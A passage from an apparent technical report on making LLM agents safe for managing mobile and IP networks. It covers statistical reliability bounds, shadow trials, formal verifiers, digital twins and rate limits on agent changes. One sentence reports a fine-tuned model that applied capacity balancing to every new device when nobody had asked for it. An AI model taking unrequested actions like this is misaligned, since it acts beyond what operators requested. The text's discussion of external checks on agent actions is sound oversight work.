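| NetConfArena | Emulated routers | 3,840 | Many tasks solved by the best models | No | No |
| ShowNet | Trade-fair network | 389 rated responses | 68% rated helpful | No, changes disabled | No |

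## Estimating a failure rate from tests

AgentRAN gave correct instructions in all ten of its runs, and MX-AI performed all ten of its actions. Before estimating an agent's failure rate in use from such results, an engineer needs to know whether the agent would do the same thing again in the same situation.

### Why the same input can produce different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token:

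probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. Decoders usually draw at random from these probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can differ.

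At a temperature of zero, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. This should make the output repeatable, but usually doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending the same prompt about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

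The same request can get different answers because computers round after each addition, which makes a sum depend slightly on its order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. This seldom changes which token the model picks, since the top two have to be almost tied, but a changed token affects the rest of the answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens and hardly at all after the first difference. The changed token may be a digit in a power setting, so an operator's agent could choose a different setting because other people were using the same server.

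Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond and colleagues found that fixing the order slowed a server from 931 to 415 tokens a second when only one of its 11 requests needed repeatable output. Their own method generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in groups of fixed size and discards any that differ, and it does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable output. Either method would easily be fast enough for an agent that acts every 86 seconds. But *DiFR* (2025) points out that fixing the order gives identical results only while the model, the software that runs it and the type of chip stay the same, and an operator that rents a model over the internet controls none of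 these.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. If AgentRAN's scheduling agent had been fully deterministic, it would have raised the broadband cap too far every time it received those measurements. Repeatability lets engineers replay a bad decision or check whether a new prompt has changed the agent's behaviour. But it also means that running the same test 100 times yields no more evidence than running it once.

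Making an agent deterministic does not remove the need for statistics. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observe that a conventional program is either right or wrong for each input, but its failures look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. The same is true of a deterministic agent, because a live network is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice.

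### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A single success rate leaves out much about how an agent fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and defined twelve metrics for them. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed.

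| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost | Outcomes varied for all models; actions were similar but their order was not |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | Little loss from faults and formats; some models lost much more than others from rewording |
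| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Better match in newer models; better separation on customer service but not on research |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the result is | Fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

The metric for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of:

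(2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in three of five attempts on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An operator can find the tasks the first agent fails and assign them to staff, but the second agent has no group of tasks that can safely be left to it.

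With only five attempts, the metric is biased slightly upward, because an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The early preprint also contained a mistake in this calculation, which Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected.

The researchers' overall score, an average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers leave safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that committed the worst possible violation in 1% of tasks would therefore still score 0.99, even though it would cause ten disasters a day if it made 1,000 changes a day.

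These results come from office work, and each benchmark used one agent design, so they don't give a failure rate for a network. The method transfers more easily. An operator could word each instruction five ways, withhold some measurements, and see whether the agent still makes the same change.

Consistency matters more the longer an agent works. If it succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts succeed is pᵏ. With p at 90%, the chance of five successes in a row is 59%. Developers often report the chance of at least one success in k attempts instead, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which for the same agent and five attempts is 99.999%, or five nines. That figure is relevant only if someone can pick out a successful attempt before the network receives the others. If each change an agent made had a 99.9% chance of being harmless, the agent would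 have only a 37% chance of getting through a day of 1,000 changes without harm. At the running example's limit of 4.8 harmful changes in 100,000, it would have a 95% chance of getting through a day without harm, but only a 24% chance of getting through a month.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made n changes and none of them was harmful. If the chance of harm is p each time and the changes are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

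(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After ten runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 26%, so the records of AgentRAN and MX-AI can't rule out an agent that fails in a quarter of its runs. Orange's 100 successes out of 100 lower the bound to 3%. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate at the bound would fail at least once in 95% of such tests, but it doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

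The same formula gives the length of a clean test for each of the limits worked out earlier.

| What the operator wants to show | Clean record needed | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4.8 harmful changes in 100,000 (the whole five-nines budget) | 62,000 changes | 2 months |
| At most 0.48 in 100,000 (a tenth of the budget) | 620,000 changes | 1.7 years |
| At most 7 in 10 million (one affected emergency call a year) | 4.3 million changes | 12 years |
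| At most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| At most one in 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |

Two months is a practical length, so a test can show that an agent is good enough for ordinary tuning of single cells. But to have a 90% chance of passing, the agent has to be about 28 times as reliable as the limit. An agent that only just met the limit would average three harmful changes in 62,000 and would pass only 5% of the time. A reliable agent is more likely to pass if the operator decides in advance to tolerate one harmful change, but the test then needs about 99,000 changes.

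### Why testing cannot reach the strictest levels

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, did this kind of arithmetic for aircraft. Their example is a system whose chance of failure must be no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. If its software handles ten inputs a second, that limit allows fewer than three failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

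Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

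A repair can also introduce a new fault, so only failure-free operation since the last repair counts fully. This is a particular problem for language models, because adding a sentence to a prompt may change the model's behaviour on any input. The cautious course is to restart the count from zero after each repair.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, they derive:

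chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the length of the clean test. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An agent that has completed the two-month test has about a 15% chance of a clean year. Those odds may be acceptable when the budget allows 17 harmful changes a year, but not for a function where one failure can kill someone.

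According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, but acknowledges elsewhere that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. They set it aside because flight controls are too fast, but an agent that acts every 86 seconds is slow. If a simulator and the model together needed two seconds for each decision, 62,000 decisions would take about 35 hours. At that rate, 1,000 simulators could get through 1.25 billion decisions, or 3,400 years of the agent's operation, in about a month. The amount of testing is therefore no longer the obstacle it was in 1993, but the results apply only to the simulated network. If the simulator's developers hadn't modelled the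 limits of Rogers' central routers, for example, deleting the routing filter would have counted as harmless in every run.

### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and the most common reply to these arguments is that they should count what they already know, such as a company's record of good software. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for an observer with no other information. Ten good products in a row therefore give about 92%, far below the confidence that a railway or an aircraft needs.

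Engineers may also have prior evidence that a program has no faults at all, perhaps because it is short and they have proved its main properties. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) discusses this approach. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program is free of faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it never fails, however long it runs. This could work for a verified, frozen scheduler like ALLSTaR's, but not for a model that makes decisions while the network runs, because such a model is known to make mistakes sometimes.

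Conservative Bayesian methods let an engineer use a modest belief without exaggerating it. The engineer states one claim, such as being 90% sure that the agent is ten times better than the limit, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case that fits the claim. After n clean actions:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

L is the limit, ε is the stricter rate and θ is the engineer's confidence before testing that the system meets the stricter rate. In the running example, L is 4.8 in 100,000 and ε is a tenth of that. If θ is 90%, about 17,000 actions without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, so the test takes 17 days instead of two months. If θ is 50%, the test requires 68,000 actions, slightly more than the simple formula does. The method requires fewer actions when there is good prior evidence, but there isn't much for language models. For example, a benchmark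 score of 98% does not justify 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 200,000.

Experience accumulates faster when many copies of an agent are running. If 100 operators ran the same agent at 1,000 changes a day each, they would together reach 62,000 changes in 15 hours. Telephone switches earned their reputation for reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite reports that the Bell system's switches were down for no more than three minutes a year, though they add that this was before a large outage in January 1990. A fleet's record is evidence only about similar networks. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knows how to convert one site's failure rate into another's.

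The remaining reply is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear plants that ruled out assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protection had to provide any further reliability needed. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, by Bishop, argues similarly that an assessment should give credit for outside measures that prevent an accident and for repairs after the first failures. This approach is the most promising for a network because an operator can reverse most bad settings, but each added protection needs its own evidence.

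Strigini (2025) points out in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses which find accidents sufficiently improbable are often wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of harm at one in a billion per action, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is mistaken and the true figure is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken.

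### Running the agent in shadow

In shadow operation, the agent receives live measurements and real requests and proposes changes, but a program discards its commands, and staff and existing software stay in control. The operator collects evidence from its own network at the full rate of 1,000 proposed changes a day, with no risk to customers. Bilal and colleagues also include replaying recorded data in their scheme for evaluating agents. Replay lets an operator test the agent on storms and past outages that may not recur during the trial.

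Someone still has to decide whether each proposal would have done harm. At three minutes each, reviewing 62,000 proposals would take about 3,100 hours, nearly two years of one person's work. A simulator could sort out the obvious cases. Checking whether a proposal differs from what the staff chose is a poor substitute, because the staff make mistakes too and two different settings may both be fine. If reviewers overlook a tenth of harmful proposals at random, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by only about a ninth. But if they always overlook the same kind of problem, as the three engineers who reviewed the Optus procedure did, the record provides no evidence of how often that problem occurs.

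In a shadow trial, the network also never reacts to the agent, so the trial is good evidence about single decisions but weak evidence about a control loop. AgentRAN cut the camera's data rate below its minimum in a situation that its own earlier decisions had created. In a shadow trial, other people's decisions would have created each situation, and the agent might never have faced that one. Swings caused by late measurements stay hidden for the same reason.

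### The assumptions that language models strain

The formula 3 ÷ n relies on independent actions, inputs that represent future use, and an agent that stays the same.

Consecutive actions in a network are rarely independent. An agent that adjusts the same cell 50 times during one quiet night has been tested in roughly one situation. If all its actions came in such groups, 62,000 actions would cover about 1,240 separate situations, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.24% instead of 0.0048%. An operator can roughly correct for this by counting situations instead of actions and testing for longer.

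The agent also has to remain the same, because a test without failures is evidence only about the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model after six weeks, the two-month test cannot be completed. An operator can avoid this by running a fixed version of the model on its own computers.

Representative inputs are the hardest to obtain. Suppose an agent is faultless on ordinary days but makes 100 harmful changes on the one day in three years of a severe storm. It averages 33 harmful changes a year, almost twice the budget, yet a 62-day test would miss the storm about 94% of the time. Conventional controllers have this weakness too, but they accept a fixed set of numbers, and engineers can test the extremes of each. A language model also accepts sentences, fault reports and documents, which have no such extremes, and engineers can't draw a representative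 sample of what operators will type in a future emergency. The results on reworded instructions show that changes that mean nothing to a person can affect what the model does.

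## Checking a change before it is applied

An operator can use an unreliable agent safely if something reliable stops its mistakes. The agent proposes changes, and a verifier, a program that checks each proposal against stated rules, decides which ones reach the network. The rate that counts against the error budget is then:

harmful changes applied = harmful changes proposed × share the verifier misses

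In the running example, the budget allows 4.8 harmful changes in 100,000. If a verifier stops 99% of harmful proposals, the model itself can make 4.8 in 1,000, or about five a day, and stay within the budget.

Such rates are also much easier to demonstrate. The agent needs about 620 changes without a harmful one, which takes 15 hours, instead of 62,000. To show that the verifier stops at least 99% of harmful changes, engineers need to test it on about 300 harmful changes of the kinds the agent might propose, and it has to stop them all. This arithmetic holds only if the model and the verifier fail independently. If the model mostly makes mistakes that the verifier can't detect, the verifier will stop far fewer than 99% of them.

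Checking an answer is often simpler than finding one, so a checker can be more reliable than the system that proposes the answer. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a small, verified program rejects every invalid proof and the model must try again. A network verifier is less trustworthy than a proof checker because it also needs an accurate description of the network.

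### A worked example of network verification

Suppose a base station connects to router A, and the server for emergency calls connects to router C. Fibre links connect A to router B and B to C, and a backup microwave link connects A directly to C. Each fibre link has a weight of 10, and the microwave link has a weight of 50. Routers choose the path with the lowest total weight, so traffic takes the fibre path, which has a total weight of 20, unless a fibre link fails.

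An operator asks the agent to keep customer traffic off the microwave link. The agent proposes a filter on router C that drops all customer traffic arriving over that link. Router C would accept the command, and customers would notice nothing that day.

The verifier first builds a model of the network. It reads the routers' configurations, adds the proposed filter and works out where each router would send each kind of packet, for any combination of working and failed links. Engineers have also given it invariants, which are conditions that must hold after every change:

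- Reachability: phones at A can reach the emergency server, even if one link fails.
- Isolation: phones can't reach the addresses that staff use to manage the routers.
- No loops: no packet passes through the same router twice.

The verifier then searches for a situation that breaks one of them. Reachability comes down to a logical formula:

call gets through = (A–B works and B–C works) or (A–C works and the filter lets the call pass)

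A program called a solver looks for a state with at most one failed link in which the formula is false. This network has only four states with at most one failed link, so a person can check them too.

| Failed link | Path of an emergency call | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A–B–C | Arrives | Arrives |
| A–B | A–C | Arrives | Dropped at C |
| B–C | A–C | Arrives | Dropped at C |
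| A–C | A–B–C | Arrives | Arrives |

The verifier rejects the change and returns a counterexample in which link A–B fails and the new filter drops an emergency call at C. The agent can use this to revise the filter, perhaps by exempting emergency calls, and submit it again. If the solver finds no counterexample to the revised filter, it has proved that the invariant holds in all four states of the model.

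A solver checks whole groups of states at once, so its advantage over testing each state separately grows quickly with the size of the network. A network with 1,000 links has 500,501 states with at most two failures. Testing them one after another, at a minute each, would take almost a year.

Three older tools established most of this method. Header space analysis, from 2012, treats a packet's header as a string of bits and each router as a function that determines where sets of these strings go. If a router sends headers beginning with 10 to B and all others beginning with 1 to C, the set 1** (where * is either bit) splits into 10* for B and 11* for C. A program can then follow sets of headers through the network rather than individual packets. VeriFlow, from the same period, sits between a network's central controller and its switches. It rechecks only the packets that a new rule can affect,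 so it is fast enough to run on every change. Batfish, from 2015, starts from router configurations, as in the example, so engineers can analyse a change before applying it to any router.

When a change involves several routers, the network has to work correctly during the change as well as after it. Bilal and colleagues point out in their review that introducing a new configuration without disruption is often the harder problem. Suppose router A sends its traffic through router B, and the operator wants both to use the microwave link, which B reaches through A. If B changes first, it sends A's packets back to A, and they loop between the two until A changes too. The verifier therefore has to check each intermediate state, or the operator has to make the changes in an order that avoids the loop.

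### Verifiers and digital twins

The proof applies to a model of the network, which may differ from the real network. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, explain that experts have to write the model by hand for each protocol and feature, and that manufacturers' software doesn't always follow the published standards. For example, the standard for route reflection, a way of passing routes between routers, specifies the order of the comparisons a router makes to choose between routes. The open-source router software FRR makes two of these comparisons in the opposite order, so a verifier that followed the standard could predict the wrong path. The paper also cites a survey in which the most common reason network operators gave for not using verifiers was missing features.

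A digital twin can avoid this problem by running the manufacturer's actual software on emulated routers. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of checking a network.

| Method | Fidelity | Size of network it can handle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model, such as Batfish | Low to medium | Large | Covers routing and packet filters but not traffic |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Needs the network's layout as an input |
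| Emulation with real router software | High | Small | Needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical copy | Highest | Smallest | Covers only a limited part |

An emulated network, or twin, tests a change under one set of conditions at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only under others. In the routing example, the filter would have passed a test with all links working. If a change is harmful in 1% of conditions and the twin tests 100 at random, it will miss the problem about 37% of the time.

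For many of the agent's changes in the running example, though, sampling may be the only way to check them. Batfish can prove that packets have a path to the core, but it doesn't represent radio signals or the load on a cell, so it can't be used to predict whether a new handover setting will overload the neighbouring cell. A simple program can keep the setting within a permitted range, and a simulator can test it with recorded traffic, but neither proves that it is safe. The 99% in the running example is therefore more plausible for routing changes than for radio settings.

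Protogeros and colleagues use emulation to improve a verifier rather than replace it. A language model edits the verifier's description of the network, and a program checks the edited description against the behaviour of a trusted simulator or emulated routers in particular situations. The verifier must accept the observed behaviour and reject any other. Each disagreement goes back to the language model as a counterexample, while a second language model generates harder tests.

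They used this method to add three routing features to a small verifier of about 3,000 lines. With Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, every attempt ended in full agreement on 544 to 648 tests, took 4 to 13 rounds and cost $19 to $42. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, failed on all three features. In one example of how the method works, the models started with the standard's order of comparisons and switched to FRR's order only after counterexamples.

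Passing the tests doesn't prove that the verifier is right. In most runs, new tests exposed errors after the verifier had passed all the original ones, and a longer search might have found more. Hand-written verifiers have the same weakness, as Protogeros and colleagues note. An accurate verifier can also be slow. On a network of 18 routers, one of the finished verifiers took 0.16 seconds to prove that traffic survives any single link failure, while another hadn't finished after 20 minutes. The language model removed most of this delay once the researchers told it that the verifier had to work on larger networks. A verifier built by a language model may also share blind spots with the agent.

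### Language models in a loop with a verifier

*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a typical loop. The language model writes a configuration, and the verifier sets up a copy of the target network in software containers and applies the configuration to it. The verifier then checks interfaces, connections between neighbouring routers, and whether selected devices can reach each other. If a check fails, the system turns the failure into a specific instruction for the next attempt. For example, it instructs the model to attach a missing interface, or to define a neighbour with the required parameters after a connection between neighbours fails. The loop ends when a configuration passes.

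How much the loop helps depends on what the verifier checks. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) used a syntax-only verifier on a small data-centre network. Only a third of the model's first attempts had valid syntax. Feedback from the verifier corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds, which raised the valid share to roughly 92%. But none of the configurations was correct, because they relied on guesses about the network's state.

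| What the model received | Correct configurations |
|---|---|
| Feedback on syntax only | 0% |
| Feedback plus the relevant parts of the current configuration | 46% |
| Feedback plus a description of those parts in ordinary language, in place of the parts themselves | 77% |

The last two percentages fit 6 and 10 successes out of 13, so the sample was probably very small, but the zero is still informative. A verifier can reject bad proposals, but it can't supply facts the model lacks, and a syntax check is a very poor test of whether a change is harmful.

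Zhou and colleagues raised the share of correct answers from 74% to 91% with MeshAgent's checks, which test the meaning of a change. The system needed only 14 rules for three kinds of network task. In the researchers' preliminary tests, training models on 10 or 20 worked examples was mostly less accurate than good prompting, because the models copied patterns from the examples. One model had learned to balance capacity when adding a switch and then did so for every new device, even when nobody had asked for it. A rule that describes what must always be true of a network also applies to requests that nobody anticipated.

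Repeated attempts have a cost that success rates hide, since each one is another chance for a harmful change to get past the verifier. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, and its attempts are independent, the share of harmful changes among those that pass is:

p × m ÷ (1 − p + p × m)

Here p is the share of proposals that are harmful, and m is the share of those that the verifier misses. With p at 4.8 in 1,000 and m at 1%, retries make almost no difference. But if half the proposals are harmful, about 1% of the changes that pass are harmful, roughly 200 times the budget. Even a good verifier therefore can't make a poor model safe to use unsupervised. An operator should also count rejections, because an agent that needs many attempts is probably working on a task beyond its ability.

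Auge and colleagues at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom went furthest in combining language models with existing tools. Their system, Aether, checks changes proposed by a person or another program. Five agents, most or all based on GPT-4o, read the purpose of the change, assess what it could affect, write a test plan and run the tests on a digital twin. The tests compare the network before and after the change to confirm that only the intended parts differ. In made-up scenarios and reconstructions of past incidents at a large internet provider, Aether detected all the errors and covered 92% to 96% of what it should have diagnosed, in 6 to 7 minutes per change. A person still has to approve every change.

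That is fast for an engineer who plans a few changes a day, but the agent in the running example makes one every 86 seconds. Four or five more changes would be due before Aether had finished checking the first. The operator could run five copies in parallel, but each would be testing a version of the network that was out of date by the time it finished. Checks this thorough suit rare changes that affect much of the network, such as those to central routers. For frequent, small changes, the operator needs fixed invariants and a verifier that responds in seconds.

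Experience with network verifiers also doesn't automatically carry over to agents. Bilal and colleagues note that a proven verifier can justify including such a check in the design, but doesn't show that any agent has worked successfully with it.

### Proofs about the code a model writes

Where a language model writes a control program in advance, as in ALLSTaR, engineers can try to prove properties of the program itself. Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the standard example, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem.

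*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed a library random data to try to make it crash. The system compiles each harness and its library into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It automatically generates a mathematical statement that the program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version.

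*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checks every step. People need to examine only the statement being proved, the description of the processor and operating system, and the checker.

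Lim and colleagues object that the statement is too narrow. A harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. In their example, a library reads data in pieces. Its harness might open a 64-byte file, read from it once and close it, and a proof correctly shows that this never fails. But the library compares each request with the size of the whole file instead of the part that remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice will run 16 bytes past the end, a serious security flaw.

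Their remedy is a harness that can turn its input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow, with any permitted values. Proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are much harder, so they have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

The same gap would affect a scheduler for a mobile network. A proof that the scheduler never crashes would be useful, because a crash could take down the cell. But it wouldn't rule out the rare fault that Elkael and colleagues found in generated schedulers, where some users got no service, because a scheduler can keep running and never serve a user. Ruling that out requires proving a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the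 hardware level* (2026), in which AI agents verified a small operating system called xv6, proves that the system doesn't crash but leaves liveness for later. "Eventually" is too weak for a scheduler, so the statement should give a limit, such as that every device with data waiting gets a turn within 100 slots.

The tools that proofs depend on can also contain errors. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the processor model its proofs relied on. *Keel* (2026) used about 64 million deliberately altered proofs to test two programs that check proofs about code for the Linux kernel. The tests exposed five bugs in the existing checker but never crashed the new one, which its developers had proved sound. An operator would do well to choose a verified checker where one exists, though errors in these tools are probably much rarer than errors in the statement being proved.

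### When the rule is formal but the request is not

A verifier checks a change against its own rules, not against the operator's request, which is in ordinary words. In the routing example, the operator asked the agent to keep customer traffic off the microwave link. Emergency callers are customers, so the filter matched the operator's wording exactly. The verifier caught the problem only because engineers had already written a rule about emergency calls.

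In his 1979 essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic objection to instructing machines in ordinary language. He argued that it would not necessarily make people's work easier, because changing the interface can add to the work of cooperating and communicating on both sides. Formal notation is useful because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense, whereas ordinary language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". As historical evidence, he cites the stagnation of Greek mathematics while it relied on words and pictures, and modern mathematics' need for symbols.

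Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. Language models have made such machines possible, but his concern about using them still applies because even a better model can't recover an intention that the operator never formed. Someone who asks for 30 Mbit/s for each emergency camera may not have decided over what period to measure it. A camera that gets 40 Mbit/s for nine minutes and nothing for one minute averages 36 Mbit/s, so it meets the requirement when measured over ten minutes but fails badly when measured minute by minute.

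The best reply to Dijkstra is that a language model can draft the formal rule and a person can confirm it. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a prototype that does this for routing policies and packet filters. An engineer describes a new rule in a sentence, such as accepting routes that carry a certain label and lead to a certain block of addresses. GPT-4 writes the configuration and, separately, a short formal description of what it should do. The engineer checks the description, and Batfish checks that the configuration matches it. If it doesn't, the model tries again.

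The new rule then goes into an existing list, and its position matters because a router applies the first rule that matches. Suppose the list already rejects routes that passed through a certain network, and a route matches both rules. The router accepts the route if the new rule is above the old one and rejects it if the new rule is below. The sentence doesn't determine which is right, so Clarify shows the engineer a route that the two versions would treat differently, and the engineer chooses what should happen to it. In the full method, each answer halves the possible positions, so a rule that overlaps with 100 others would need at most seven questions. The prototype can only put the rule at the top or the bottom of the list.

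Such conflicts are common. Mondal and colleagues found overlapping rules with opposite effects in 69 of 237 packet filters at a large cloud provider and in 38% of 11,088 filters on a university campus. The campus figure was still 19% after excluding cases where one rule is an exception to a broader one. In a test network with three routers, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, but Clarify still had to ask the engineer 17 questions to build 14 policies. Newer models would have needed the answers too, because the model's ability was not the limiting factor.

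This reply concedes much of Dijkstra's argument, since the network follows the formal rule instead of the sentence. The language model saves the engineer from writing the rule, but someone still has to understand it. GPT-4 also produces both the configuration and the description. If it misreads the sentence the same way twice, the two will match and Batfish will find nothing wrong, so the engineer has to catch the mistake. People miss omissions in short documents, as the three reviewers of the Optus procedure did. Asking the engineer about specific cases is probably safer than asking for approval of a rule, because the engineer then has to decide what the network should do.

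When the agent makes 1,000 changes a day, engineers can't confirm a new rule for each one, but they can confirm a fixed set of invariants once and have the verifier check every change against them. A person then has to step in only when someone gives the agent a new kind of goal.

A verifier can stop only the harmful changes that break a rule in that set of rules. If it enforces the rules perfectly but 5% of harmful changes break none of them, it stops the other 95%, and the model's tolerable error rate is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 4.8 in 1,000. The deletion that brought down Rogers' network might well have passed such a verifier, since only a rule about the number of routes each router can hold would have blocked it. Engineers can add such a rule after an outage, but harmful changes that no rule covers will still reach the network, where the operator can only detect and reverse them.

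## Limiting the harm of a wrong action

The downtime caused by a harmful change that reaches the network depends on how long the change lasts and how many customers it affects, represented by D and f in the error-budget formula. An operator can reduce both without improving the language model.

### Limits on the size and rate of changes

AgentRAN's power agent may change a device's target signal quality by at most 3 decibels at a time, which roughly doubles or halves it. The target must also stay between −15 and 18 decibels, but at one decision a second, the agent can cross that whole range in about 11 seconds. At the bottom, the signal would be about 30 times weaker than the noise and the device would probably lose its connection, so the step limit only delays an outage by a few seconds.

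Elkael and colleagues report that the agents repeatedly took maximum steps towards a target, and present this as a useful strategy that nobody had programmed. An agent with a wrong target would reach it in the same way.

An operator therefore also needs to limit how far a setting can move over a longer period. In A1GENT, Li and colleagues keep the total handover adjustment within 6 decibels in either direction, require a wait between adjustments, and cap the number of steps in a given period. If an operator allowed three steps of 1.1 decibels an hour, the agent would need more than an hour to reach the 6-decibel limit, giving someone time to notice. A policy change can also carry an expiry time, after which the old value returns automatically.

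Such limits also slow down correct responses. Raising a device's target by 12 decibels takes four steps, so an agent that acts every 86 seconds would need more than four minutes. An operator can reduce this problem by limiting only changes in the dangerous direction. In AgentRAN's emergency trial, the camera lost capacity because the agent raised the broadband cap too far, so a guardrail could allow cuts of any size but only small increases.

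These measures work only if a program outside the language model enforces the limits, because the model may fail to follow a limit that exists only in its prompt. A1GENT's code checks every action just before sending it. AgentRAN's prompts contain the agents' limits, but the paper doesn't explain whether separate code enforces them too.

### The Simplex architecture

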